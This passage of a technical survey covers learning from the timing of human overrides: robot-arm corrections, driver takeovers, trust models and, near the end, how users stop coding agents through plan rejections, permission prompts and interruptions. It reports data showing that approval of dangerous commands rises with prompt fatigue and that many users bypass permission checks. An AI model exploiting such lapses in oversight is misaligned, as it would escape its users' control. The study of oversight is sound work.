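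The size of the penalty matters as well. Iavorskaia and colleagues keep it small compared with the reward for success and apply it to only a limited number of overrides per attempt. Suppose success is worth 1, λ is 0.05 and ρ is 0.5. The penalty for an override then totals at most 0.1, so a robot that expects to succeed will still go to the socket, whereas a ban would keep it away. The penalty only gives it a reason not to linger there, which is what an impatient overseer wants.

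*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) uses estimated task progress to choose which steps to correct. A model trained on demonstrations estimates how far along the task is, and the method looks for a stretch before the override where that estimate drops by more than a set margin. Only that stretch loses credit, and only if the learner had rated the robot's action above the human's. A perfectly steady hover would lose no credit because the estimate wouldn't drop, although in practice the model also picked out hesitation before an insertion. Average success on five real tasks was 82.5%, compared with 58% for HIL-SERL.

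Q-OIL adds a small bonus to the steps the human controls and doesn't penalise the steps before the override, where the robot was stuck. It also keeps the bonus from spreading back to those earlier steps. The robot learns that the human's way out is worth trying, but doesn't learn to avoid the place where it stalled.

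## How expertise, trust and the machine's record shift the timing

How long people put up with a stalled robot also depends on who is watching and how well the robot has done so far. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, a study from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, compared people with different amounts of experience watching the same robot.

### Novices and experts watching the same recordings

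The CSIRO team recorded a simulated robot exploring four tunnel maps. Each recording included a planned failure, such as getting stuck at a dead end. Twenty-seven people watched the recordings and could step in once per run by placing a waypoint for the robot to drive to. The researchers later sorted them by self-reported experience into 11 novices, 11 intermediates and 5 experienced operators. They timed each override from when the robot had been stuck at the planned failure for 10 seconds.

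Novices stepped in earlier than both intermediate (p = 0.0016) and experienced operators (p = 0.0028), and the overall effect of expertise on timing was significant (F(2, 96) = 5.35, p = 0.006). The scenario had a larger effect, explaining about 31% of the variation on a measure equivalent to the one for expertise, which explained about 10% of the variation left after allowing for the scenario.

The 96 in that test shows that the researchers treated all 108 runs as independent, although each person contributed four. Someone who habitually steps in early therefore counts as four pieces of evidence, which makes the p-values too small. The comparison is based on 27 people, only five of them experienced.

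The novices mostly mentioned obvious signs, such as the robot standing still or sitting close to a wall, so their early overrides don't show that they foresaw the failure. In some runs the robot also hesitated or struggled before it reached the planned failure. A novice who steps in at that point acts before the failure but is reacting to trouble that has already begun. Experienced operators know that the robot often recovers, so they wait, as the experienced drivers in He and colleagues' simulator may have done.

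A learner could check which event a person is responding to. If someone's overrides come a consistent few seconds after each hesitation but at varying times relative to the failures, they are probably reacting to the hesitations.

After each run, participants rated their own timing as early, timely or late. The researchers published comments but no tally of the ratings, and some of the comments do not fit the group pattern. One novice wrote, "I could have intervened quicker." An experienced operator thought that with more patience they might have seen the robot return to the most efficient route by itself.

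Confidence is no better a guide. Among the 19 people who rated their confidence, novices averaged 7.0 out of 10, experienced operators 6.8 and intermediates 4.2. When the researchers continued the simulation from each waypoint, the robot did not cover significantly more area after a novice's help than alone (p = 0.13), but it did after help from the other two groups.

The rules of the experiment may have affected the timing too. People who can step in only once have a reason to wait. But placing the waypoint also ended the run, so anyone who wanted to finish had a reason to place it early.

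*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) found similar cues in a follow-up with a real four-legged robot outdoors. Its 20 participants, mostly novices, said they stepped in mainly when the robot stopped, slowed down or went back over ground it had already explored.

### Earlier corrections for a competent robot

A robot's track record also affects when people step in, though not in the way researchers had expected. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people supervised a robot arm at Yale. Each person watched 64 attempts to put a coloured shape into the matching hole, and could grab the arm at any time to guide it. Half the participants had a competent robot, whose planned movement would have succeeded in 75% of trials, and half had an incompetent one, whose planned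 movement would have succeeded in 25%. When the robot was going to fail, it headed for a hole of the wrong colour or missed the holes altogether.

The researchers told participants that the robot was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded more often. In fact it followed fixed plans, and everyone received the full bonus.

The arm also moved in one of three ways. Predictable motion took a short, efficient route. Legible motion exaggerated the direction of the target so that people could recognise the target early. Illegible motion started out towards other targets.

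| Published result | Competent robot | Incompetent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Time to correction, legible motion | 13.60 s | 14.79 s |
| Time to correction, predictable motion | 13.48 s | 14.30 s |
| Path remaining at correction, legible motion | 16.1% | 4.4% |
| Path remaining at correction, predictable motion | 14.2% | 4.6% |
| Successes that people corrected anyway | 9.8% | 2.0% |
| Failures that people left uncorrected | 2.8% | 11.3% |

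People corrected the competent robot earlier with both legible motion (p < 0.0001) and predictable motion (p = 0.002). Wang and colleagues report no such difference for illegible motion. Their timing tests treat every correction as independent, although only ten people supervised each combination of competence and motion.

Wang and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They expected people to trust the competent robot and therefore correct it later, miss more of its failures and make fewer unnecessary corrections. They now suggest that people expect a lot of a competent robot and step in at the first sign of trouble, but give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt until it is clearly about to fail.

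Some of the difference in timing may come from the mix of necessary and unnecessary corrections. An unnecessary correction has to come before the robot succeeds, whereas people can correct a real failure at the last moment. The competent robot received more unnecessary corrections, and the published averages combine both kinds.

The last row of the table is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Thirty people supervised the incompetent robot, which was going to fail in 48 of each person's 64 trials, or 1,440 trials in all. If they had missed 11.3% of those failures and corrected 2.0% of the successes, they would have made about 1,290 corrections, but the paper reports 1,411. Swapping the two percentages in the last row gives about 1,410.

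Wang and colleagues also report that failures made up 4.1% of the uncorrected trials for the incompetent robot and 7.1% for the competent one. These figures, too, make sense only if they are swapped. The most likely explanation is that the labels of the two conditions got mixed up for both measures. If so, people missed more failures by the competent robot, as the researchers had first predicted.

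The result for unnecessary corrections passes the same check. People corrected the competent robot 539 times, but it was going to fail in only 480 trials, so at least 59 corrections were unnecessary. That is at least 4.1% of its successes, so the 2.0% in the table can't be the competent robot's rate. The counts can't confirm or refute the timing result.

### Does trust delay overrides?

Many researchers, including Zhu and colleagues, assume that trust affects when people override a machine. *Do you trust me?*, a study of drivers' responses to automated evasive manoeuvres, summarises earlier work in which drivers who trusted the automation more took over later or not at all, and those who trusted it less were more likely to take over without being asked.

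In the experiment in *Explicit behaviors affected by driver's trust in a driving automation system* (2019), drivers who trusted adaptive cruise control more tended to brake later when it failed. Drivers who crashed had higher trust than those who didn't, except for one who avoided a crash by braking very hard.

These findings concern how much people trust a machine, whereas the Yale researchers varied how often the machine succeeded. Trust need not follow the success rate. In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021) primed 42 people to trust a system too much or too little, then showed them 30 videos of takeover situations. Participants quickly adjusted their stated trust to the system's accuracy, which was 95%, 80% or 70%, but the trust they showed in their behaviour still depended on the priming.

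Differences in attention could explain much of the disagreement. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, put 40 people in a simulated car that let them watch videos while it drove. One drive was sunny and uneventful, while the other had heavy rain, slight swerves and a threat to half of the participants' pay.

| Average per drive | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, from 1 to 7 | 5.72 | 3.77 |
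| Manual takeovers | 1.32 | 3.32 |
| Time spent looking at the video | 42% | 27% |

The study counts takeovers without timing them, and the swerves gave drivers more to object to. Still, it suggests how trust could cause a delay, since a driver who spends more time looking at a video will notice some problems later. At Yale, people stood beside the arm with no other task, so trust was less likely to delay them. If the labels for missed corrections were indeed mixed up, people may have watched the competent robot less closely and missed more failures, but acted sooner on the errors they did notice.

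High expectations of a machine should delay an override when an error resembles normal operation, and bring it forward when the error stands out. Drivers in the study by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues may have waited because the gap normally shrinks before the cruise control brakes. A robot arm heading for the wrong hole looks wrong much sooner, at least when its motion reveals the target. This explanation would fit the lack of a reported difference for illegible motion, which makes an error harder to recognise.

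Effort is another plausible explanation. People corrected the incompetent robot about 47 times each, compared with 18 times for the competent one, and letting the arm carry the shape most of the way leaves less distance to push it. But if stepping in takes the same effort with both robots, Korkmaz and Bıyık's model predicts earlier overrides of the incompetent one, because a person who expects it to do badly has more to gain by taking over.

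The stakes probably matter too. A person who corrects a misplaced shape at the last moment loses almost nothing by waiting, whereas a driver who waits may crash. People can therefore more safely give a poorly performing robot the benefit of the doubt at a workbench than on a road. Ebinger and colleagues can't separate the effect of the stakes from that of the car's record because they changed both at once.

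Boredom with a failing robot is the least supported explanation. The Yale participants missed more failures in the first half of the session than in the second, and boredom should produce the opposite pattern. If the correction counts are right, participants caught about 97% of the incompetent robot's failures.

The kind of failure may matter as well as the number. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), participants watched videos of a robot failing at a pick-and-place task and then bet on either the robot or a coin toss. Mistakes such as putting an object in the wrong place damaged the robot's perceived reliability least. The failures at Yale were all of this kind, so people there might have overridden the robot at different times if it had fumbled its movements or stalled.

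### Estimating an overseer's offset

To tell whether an override is unusually early, a learner needs an estimate of the overseer's usual timing. It can start by estimating the overseer's offset, the average time from some reference event to the override. The offset is negative if the overseer tends to act before the event. In the corridor example, if the event is the cart reaching the boundary, the offset is L − M.

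With only a few overrides from a person, their own average is unreliable, so the learner should combine it with the average for similar people:

estimated offset = w · (own average) + (1 − w) · (group average)

w = nτ² / (nτ² + σ²)

Here n is the number of overrides from this person, τ is the standard deviation of offsets between people, and σ is the standard deviation of one person's overrides around their own average.

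Suppose people override one second after the event on average, with τ at 1 second and σ at 2 seconds. A new overseer's first four overrides come one second before the event on average. The weight w is 0.5, so the estimated offset is zero. After 36 overrides with the same average, w is 0.9 and the estimated offset is −0.8 seconds. An override one second before the event is then normal for this person, although it is two seconds earlier than the group average. An override five seconds before the event is still unusual, and the learner should look for an explanation in the situation.

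The reference event has to be something everyone objects to, or the offset will include part of the objection. If an overseer objects to open drinks near electronics, and the learner measures the offset from the laptop's edge and corrects for it, the objection disappears from the data.

Recorded runs with planned failures, like CSIRO's, would provide suitable events, because every new overseer could watch the same ones. But a handful of events would not be enough. If the CSIRO times are in seconds, the published sums of squares imply a standard deviation of about 107 seconds among people in the same group watching the same scenario. Part of that variation comes from differences between people, which the learner is meant to measure, but the rest is noise.

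The group average also needs care. Liang and colleagues report that mean takeover times at four vehicle manufacturers ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, so one company's average could be more than two seconds off for another's cars. Jiang and colleagues gave each simulated operator a personal value, drawn from the distribution for novices or experts, and kept it fixed throughout a run. Their value was the distance between the robot and the waypoint, but the same method would work for timing.

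Asking people how much they trust the machine won't replace these measurements. *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance* (2025) gives each driver a personal trust threshold above which they use the automation. A driver whose trust is 0.6 will engage it if their threshold is 0.4 but not if it is 0.7. Trust in other people can mislead too. In *From Initial to Situational Automation Trust*, young men who trusted others more had lower initial trust in automation, yet reacted more slowly when they shared the driving with it.

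The offset also has to change with the machine's record. At Yale, corrections came 0.8 to 1.2 seconds earlier when the robot was competent. If the same happens as a robot improves during training, a learner with a fixed offset may wrongly conclude that the overseer has begun to object to more things. If people instead pay less attention as the robot improves, as Zhu and colleagues assume, their overrides will come later and the learner may make the opposite mistake. The learner should therefore estimate whether each overseer's overrides come earlier or later as the robot improves.

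People also differ in how strongly they respond to the machine's record. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) fitted models of trust to people supervising a robotic system. About 59% had an "ambivalent" response to its performance, 33% a pessimistic one and 8% an optimistic one. Recent events may count for more than the whole record. Drivers in Ebinger and colleagues' study lost trust as soon as the automation failed, but their trust had begun to recover ten seconds after the second failure ended.

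A good estimate of the offset is enough to correct the timing, but it won't show what causes the offset. *Human-Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles* (2024) fitted an accumulation model to drivers' voluntary interventions, with separate parameters for each person. The estimates of how fast a driver gathered evidence and how much the driver needed tended to rise together. A driver who gathers evidence quickly but needs a lot of it can override at the same time as one who gathers it slowly and needs little.

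One result suggests that personal offsets may matter less than this implies. Wang and Fitzgerald used 876 corrections from 120 people in the Yale experiments to predict how soon the next correction would come. Five of their six models did about as well on people absent from the training data as on people whose other corrections were in it.

However, the models had no information about who was supervising, so the test can't show how much a personal offset would help. The best model's average error was also about 0.9 seconds in the tests used to choose its settings, as large as some of the timing differences between the competent and incompetent robots. A direct test would give the model each person's earlier corrections and measure whether its predictions of later ones improve.

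## Does timing improve the inference? A test with physical corrections

Predicting when a person will step in helps with planning, but a learner mostly has to infer what the person wanted from when they stepped in. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang and colleagues test this by comparing a model that infers a person's goal from where they grab a robot arm with one that also uses when they grab it.

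Wang and colleagues use data from the shape-placing task at Yale, covering 120 participants and 7,435 episodes, 3,585 of which include corrections. They credit all of the data to the earlier Yale study by Wang and colleagues, which reports only 60 participants and 3,840 trials, and they don't explain the difference. They use only the first correction in each episode.

The goal in these models is a gripper position from which the shape will drop into its hole. To find out which positions work, the researchers dropped real blocks from 100 positions, picked the simulator that best matched the outcomes, and then simulated 100,000 more drops for each shape. This gave them a true distribution of goals to score each model's estimate against.

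### Predicting the moment of a correction

The timing predictor is a transformer, a neural network that processes sequences. It receives seven features of the robot's motion at every step of the path.

| Feature | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Natural direction | Whether the robot moves in the direction of a smooth, natural movement to the goal |
| Natural position | How far the robot is from where such a movement would take it in the next quarter-second |
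| Directness | Whether the robot heads straight for the goal |
| Consistency | Whether the robot keeps the direction of the previous step |
| Legibility | How clearly the path so far points to the goal, with more weight on its early part |
| Distance | How far the robot still is from the goal |
| Optimality | How much of a detour the latest step adds |

For each step t, the network gives C(t), the probability that the person has made a correction by then. The probability of a correction at exactly that step is

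P(t) = C(t) − C(t − 1)

If C rises from 0.30 to 0.34, the chance of a correction at that step is 4%. Like f(t) in survival analysis, this figure accounts for the person not having stepped in before. The network's C can fall, so Wang and colleagues set the resulting negative probabilities to zero. They also average the result over a 1.2-second window, which is as long as many of the latencies in the driving studies, so the model uses timing only coarsely.

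They compare this predictor with a Boltzmann model, the usual model of corrections in earlier work. A Boltzmann model assumes that people choose among options with probabilities that grow exponentially with reward, as in the off-button formula in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. The worse the robot's motion, the likelier the correction. In this task, better motion means a shorter path, and the optimality feature expresses this for a single step. If the robot moves a distance s, and its shortest remaining distance to the goal changes from d₁ to d₂, the formula in the paper reduces to

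exp(−(s + d₂ − d₁))

With distances in centimetres, a one-centimetre step straight towards the goal scores 1, because the remaining distance falls by as much as the robot moves. A step at right angles to the goal scores about 0.37, and a step directly away from it about 0.14. The experiment's baseline is the same transformer with this feature as its only input.

Over 200 random splits of the data, the seven-feature model labelled individual steps more accurately than the baseline and came closer to the true number of corrected runs. It also predicted the time of correction more accurately, except when the data included only corrections from the first 70% of the path. As the data took in later corrections, both models got worse at labelling steps, but their timing errors shrank. Wang and colleagues attribute the smaller timing errors to the large number of late corrections. When most corrections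 come near the end, even a crude guess of "near the end" will be close.

To see which features mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time. Without the optimality feature, accuracy fell in every data set except the one limited to the first 70% of the path, so the Boltzmann model seems to be partly right. Removing the two features that compare directions also lowered accuracy somewhat in the middle sets. Removing the distance to the goal improved accuracy in three of the four sets. Wang and colleagues infer that people pay less attention to distance than to whether the robot moves as expected. But if people ignored distance, removing it should have made little difference. The clear improvement suggests that the network had been learning false patterns from it. The result doesn't count against the progress-based rule of Teegavarapu and colleagues, because that rule depends on the change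 in progress over several steps, not on the remaining distance.

### Does the prediction depend on history?

Wang and colleagues conclude from the good predictions that people's decisions depend on the path so far and not only on the current state. The comparison doesn't establish this, because both models receive the whole sequence. The relevant comparison would have been with a version of the network that saw only the current step, which they didn't test.

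Another problem with treating the network as a model of what people react to is that it can apparently use movements the person never saw. For each corrected run, the researchers joined the path the robot had executed to the part it had planned but not carried out, and the only masking they describe handles paths of different lengths. If the plan ends over the wrong hole, the network may predict a correction for that reason, while the person had to guess where the arm was going. A robot has access to its own plan, so it can reasonably use the full path to interpret a correction. But good predictions from the full path are weak evidence about which movements alarmed the person.

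### Working back to the goal

Once the network can predict correction times for a known goal, the learner can use Bayes' rule to infer an unknown goal from the time of a correction. For each candidate goal, it recalculates the features as if that goal were the true one and computes how probable a correction was at the moment it came. Suppose the person grabs the arm just after it passes the red hole on its way to the blue one. A correction at that moment is more likely if the goal is red, because the arm has just started moving away from it, than if the goal is blue, because the arm is still moving towards it.

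Wang and colleagues call this the WHEN model. With ξ for the robot's planned path, t for the time of the correction and g for a candidate goal,

P(g | t, ξ) ∝ P(t | g, ξ)

This form assumes that all candidates are equally likely beforehand. The candidates are spaced one centimetre apart on a grid covering 40 by 60 centimetres around the holes.

The WHERE model ignores the time. A small neural network uses the gripper's position when the person grasps it and the velocity of the person's first movement to predict where the person will let go. The learner then computes how probable that release point would be for each candidate goal, using a distribution fitted to how far from the true goal people released the arm.

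The COMBINED model multiplies the two, with a weight α on the timing:

P(g | everything) ∝ P(t | g, ξ)^α · P(predicted release | g)^(1−α)

Wang and colleagues set α to 0.8, which gives the timing a weight of 0.8 and the grasp and first movement a weight of 0.2. Suppose the timing is three times as probable if the goal is red as if it is blue, but the grasp and first movement are four times as probable if it is blue. Multiplying these likelihoods without weights gives blue a probability of 57%. With the weights, the odds for red are 3^0.8 to 4^0.2, or about 2.4 to 1.3, so the learner gives red a probability of 65%.

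Wang and colleagues chose an α of 0.8 because it gave the best results in five runs on corrections from the first 80% of the path. This doesn't mean that timing was four times as informative as position, because the best weight also depends on how each model distributes its probability. A model that spreads its probability thinly needs a high weight to have any influence, and one that concentrates it too narrowly needs a low weight to limit the errors it causes.

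### Where timing helped and where it hurt

The researchers scored each model by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution, a measure of mismatch that is zero for a perfect guess. They repeated the comparison over 50 random splits of the data, for four cumulative sets of corrections.

COMBINED came significantly closer to the true goal than WHEN or WHERE alone when the set contained only corrections from the first 70%, 80% or 90% of the path. This held for each of the four hole positions. With all corrections included, COMBINED did worse than WHERE. The loss came from the two middle holes, as the models were about equal at the outer two.

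The researchers then replaced the predicted release point with the real one. In that test COMBINED never beat WHERE, however early the corrections were. People had usually let go of the arm very close to the hole, so the release point already gave the answer.

Wang and colleagues show the size of these differences only in plots, and their text reports which ones were significant. The significance tests need some caution because the 50 splits reuse the same episodes. They show that the result doesn't depend on a lucky split, but not that it would hold for new participants. Every shape and colour in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the experiment doesn't show whether the timing model works for a goal it has never seen.

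The reversal between 90% and 100% comes from corrections in the last tenth of the path, which were probably very common. At least when the incompetent robot's motion was legible or predictable, people in the earlier Yale study corrected it so late that more than half of those corrections must have come in the last tenth. So the data on which timing helped may well have been the minority.

The loss on the full set doesn't show that the timing of a late correction is misleading. With α at zero, COMBINED is identical to WHERE, so a weight tuned on late corrections should have done about as well as position alone, but Wang and colleagues kept the weight they had tuned on earlier corrections. A learner could avoid the loss by lowering the weight on timing as the arm nears the end of its path.

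### What the time adds to the position

The three models don't fully separate when from where, despite their names. The grasp position is the robot's position at the moment of the correction, so the planned path and the time determine it, and the WHEN model already contains it. Compared with WHERE, the WHEN model mainly adds the rest of the path, both how the arm got there and where it would have gone next. The improvement could therefore come from knowing what the robot was doing as much as from knowing when the person acted.

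COMBINED also treats the time and the grasp as independent given the goal and the path, which can't be strictly true if one determines the other. In support of this assumption, Wang and colleagues report that timing has almost no correlation with the grasp's horizontal position relative to the goal (0.09 and 0.04), although it does correlate with the grasp's height (−0.60) because the arm descends as it moves. But two variables can be strongly related even when their correlation is near zero. Early grasps may be scattered twenty centimetres to the left and right of the goal and late ones only two, with the same average offset. If so, the time indicates how far to trust the position, and a model that assumes independence can't learn this.

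COMBINED's weights could also improve the score without any help from timing. WHERE's distribution was fitted to real release points, but the model applies it to predicted ones, which contain the network's errors. The distribution is therefore likely to be too narrow, especially for early corrections, when the person still has a long way to push. COMBINED raises it to the power 0.2, which makes a bell curve about 2.2 times as wide.

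Suppose that, in one dimension, the true goal positions have a standard deviation of 1 cm, and WHERE's guess has the right width but is centred 3 cm off. Averaged over the true distribution, the divergence is 4.5. Widening the guess lowers it to 1.3. If the centre is exactly right, widening raises the divergence from 0 to 0.4. So a widened WHERE model would do better on early corrections and worse on late ones, where the hand is already near the hole, and it would gain nothing from the real release point. The experiment showed the same pattern.

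Wang and colleagues don't say in which direction they compute the divergence, although the argument depends on it. They also don't report a widened WHERE model, so the published comparisons don't show how much of the improvement is due to timing. Keeping the weights and replacing the timing term with a constant would be an easy way to check.

### When actions reveal little

Research on how people guess one another's goals makes the pattern more believable. *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference* (Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky, 2024) gives the example of a guard who watches someone approach a locked conference room with a lounge beyond it. The steps up to the door are the same for either destination, so the guard can only judge by whether the person pauses there. Someone who lingers at the door probably wanted to get into the room, while someone who walks past without stopping was probably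 going to the lounge.

In their experiment, 95 people judged which of two targets a player was aiming for in Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. They relied mainly on the player's moves, and the player's thinking time mattered most when the moves were uninformative. In *Goal Recognition with Timing Information*, Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky describe an algorithm that infers a goal from both moves and thinking time.

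How much a pause reveals also depends on the puzzle. When the participants played the puzzles themselves, they thought for an average of 2.84 seconds before the key move if the goal was easy and 7.75 seconds if it was hard. In puzzles where one goal had two good routes and the other had only one, they averaged 6.83 seconds for the first goal and 5.94 seconds for the second. A long pause is therefore good evidence of the player's goal in the first kind of puzzle but poor evidence in the second, although people pause for a reason in both.

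In the Yale task, the overseer pushes the robot arm all the way to the right hole, so the learner can use the direction and end point of the push as well as its timing. A stop button press has no direction or end point, so the task may understate the value of timing for emergency stops. But the learner would also have less evidence to check its interpretation against, so a mistake about latency or forecast margin would do more damage.

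### From goals to prohibitions

The Yale participants all wanted to get each shape into the hole of its own colour. Nobody objected to anything that another participant would have allowed. The learner had to find a place the arm should go to, and most of the seven features describe the arm's motion in relation to that place. None of the features measures the distance to something the arm should avoid, so the model cannot represent a forbidden set.

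A correction also reveals much less about a prohibition than about a goal. When a person moves the arm away from a laptop, the release point shows one allowed position but not where the forbidden area begins, so timing could add more to the inference.

Wang and colleagues measure how early a correction is by how much of the path the robot has completed, so an "early" correction doesn't necessarily anticipate the harm. They tried no cutoff below 70% because earlier corrections made up only 6.5% of the data. A grab at 95% of the path comes before the harm if the person objects to a shape being in the wrong hole, but it is late if the person objects to the arm heading for the wrong hole at all.

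The researchers planned every path in advance, so they know how each run would have ended without the correction. A test of prohibitions should keep this feature because it lets researchers determine what harm a correction prevented, at least at a workbench.

A test could use the same kind of arm to carry a cup across a bench with a laptop on it. Each participant draws a card at random with a rule the learner doesn't see, such as "never over the keyboard" or "never within 20 centimetres of the laptop". Cautious people are then as likely to get a narrow rule as a wide one, and the experimenter knows the forbidden set exactly. Participants stop the arm with a button instead of touching it. They lose a little money for each stop and much more when the arm breaks the rule, which gives them a reason not to wait until the last moment.

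Some paths should enter the forbidden area, some should pass close by, and others should head toward it but turn away before entering. The arm should travel each path at more than one speed, so that the learner can distinguish the location of the boundary from the effects of delays and margins measured in seconds. The arm should also sometimes stall in a permitted place, to test whether the learner wrongly treats the place as forbidden when the overseer steps in out of impatience.

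The experimenter would then train the same learner on different amounts of information:

- which runs the person stopped, but not when
- which runs the person stopped, with a false time taken at random from that person's other stops
- which runs the person stopped and the true time
- the true time, plus the person's usual offset from a boundary that the learner already knew

If the true time does no better than the false one, any improvement over the first version comes from the extra modelling rather than the timing. The score should count the area the learner wrongly forbids separately from the area it wrongly allows, using people and rules not in the training data. If people do stop the arm because of where they expect it to go, a learner that takes the true time at face value should forbid too much of the bench, and knowing the person's offset should shrink the forbidden area towards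 what the rule on the card forbids.

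## When people stop software agents

On a test bench, the experimenter can measure from the edge of the laptop. There is rarely anything similar for software agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on their own, such as changing a company's code or booking a flight on a website. If an agent rewrites the wrong function, nothing collides, and the user may object at once, ten minutes later or the next morning.

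Users can also undo most of what agents do. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through the company's programming interface appeared irreversible. In the safe-set model, overseers step in when harm is about to become unavoidable, so the model explains few stops of an agent whose mistakes can be reversed. A user who waits to step in mostly loses time. But some actions, such as deleting files that have no backup, have a last safe moment just before the command runs.

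### Early and late without a collision

A user can override an agent at four points.

| Override | When it happens | What the user can judge |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting a plan | Before the agent carries out any of it | A description of the intended work |
| Refusing permission | Before a single action runs | One command or edit |
| Interrupting | While the agent is working | The output so far, if the user is watching |
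| Undoing or rejecting work | After the agent has finished | The result |

A refusal always comes before the action it blocks, but it can come long after the step the user objects to. Suppose an agent misdiagnoses a bug at step 5 and asks at step 40 for permission to restructure the database. The user's refusal is early if they object to the restructuring, but 35 steps late if they object to the diagnosis.

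*SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates the users of coding agents, sorts their objections into corrections, rejections, interruptions and changes of direction. Its "rejected" category includes refusing to let an action run and reverting one that has run. This grouping is reasonable for studying whether users push back, but it combines some of the earliest overrides with some of the latest.

### Steps, tokens and seconds

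Anthropic measures the work of Claude Code, its coding agent, in turns. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by early January 2026 one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. Anthropic calls turn length an imperfect measure of autonomy, partly because a faster model or several helper agents working in parallel can finish the same task sooner.

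*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) counts steps instead, such as a click by the agent or the user. A step count doesn't depend on the model's speed, but one step may open a file and the next may run tests for ten minutes. A third option is counting tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) uses tokens to compare the cost of coding sessions. Its totals include text the model has already read and reuses, so the count can rise quickly while the user sees little new text.

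Latency is best measured in seconds, even though blame is assigned to steps, because people take about as long to reach for the stop key whether the agent is fast or slow. Suppose a user needs 30 seconds to notice a bad edit. If the agent takes a step every six seconds, the interruption comes five steps after the edit. If it works 2.5 times as fast, the interruption comes 12 or 13 steps after. A 10-step blame window, like the one Xia and colleagues use for robots, would include the edit in the first case and miss it in the second. The learner should therefore subtract the latency in seconds from the time of the interruption, then look up which step the agent was taking at that earlier time.

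### Refusals at a prompt

How quickly a person answers an agent's permission prompt depends partly on how soon they are available, as with a takeover request in a car. The car keeps moving while the driver reacts, but the agent's action waits for an answer. A user who refuses after ten minutes may have been thinking hard or may have been away from the screen.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. A plan covers the whole approach, so it gives the user more to disagree with. A rejection may also be a request for changes, so a learner shouldn't treat everything in a rejected plan as forbidden.

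Users may have objected to some of the 97% of single actions they approved. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Those who saw 50 or more prompts may also differ from those who saw fewer, so fatigue may not explain the whole decline.

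These figures give a rough estimate of how strongly a user's answer indicates whether a command is dangerous. If users refuse 13.6% of dangerous commands and 3% of harmless ones, a refusal is about 4.5 times as likely for a dangerous command, but an approval is only about 1.1 times as likely for a harmless one. A learner should therefore change its beliefs much more after a refusal than after an approval.

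Approvals may deserve more weight for some actions than for others. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. 21% said they often let agents read passwords and other sensitive files without closely reviewing the request, compared with 36% for accessing the internet or connected tools. Developers who reviewed code carefully were not clearly more careful with approval prompts. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant.

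Many actions never trigger a permission prompt. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code's command-line users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Since 14 August, new sessions on several subscription plans have defaulted to an automatic check in place of most prompts. The learner needs to know which permission setting was active, because a user can't refuse an action they were never asked about.

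### Interruptions and experience

Anthropic found that people approve more actions automatically as they gain experience with Claude Code, but also interrupt it more.

| Claude Code users | New | Experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic's interpretation is that new users check actions one by one, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. If so, experience changes how people supervise, but not necessarily what they object to. The experienced users' approach resembles the patience of experienced robot operators, although the figures don't show how long users waited before interrupting the agent.

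Longer turns could produce the same increase. If every user interrupts at 0.5% of steps, a 10-step turn has a 4.9% chance of being interrupted and a 19-step turn has a 9.1% chance. Experienced users who give the agent about twice as much work per turn would therefore interrupt nearly twice as many turns, even though they are no more likely to interrupt at any given step. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, and that the default settings push new users towards approving each action. Its employees' interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. To compare users or periods, researchers would need the rate per step or per minute of work.

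The SWE-chat data come from almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers agreed to make public. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns and pushed back in a message after another 45.7%. The second figure is less certain because a language model classified which messages were pushback, and it agreed with human judges on only 79% of a test sample.

Some of the interruptions were probably refusals at an approval prompt. Baumann and colleagues found that 14.7% of interrupted turns ended just as the agent handed over a finished plan, although such hand-overs made up only 0.1% of its actions. They conclude that users often interrupt between planning and execution, which is also when the agent asks for approval of the plan. The published totals imply that between a third and a half of the hand-overs ended in an interruption, depending on which sessions the count covers. That is close to the 39% of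 plans that users reject in Anthropic's data. A learner that treats these interruptions as spontaneous would attribute them to the agent's last few actions rather than to the plan.

### Why users interrupt

Anthropic had Claude group the reasons for 500,000 interruptions in Claude Code.

| Reason | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% |
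| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
| To change the requirements | 5% |

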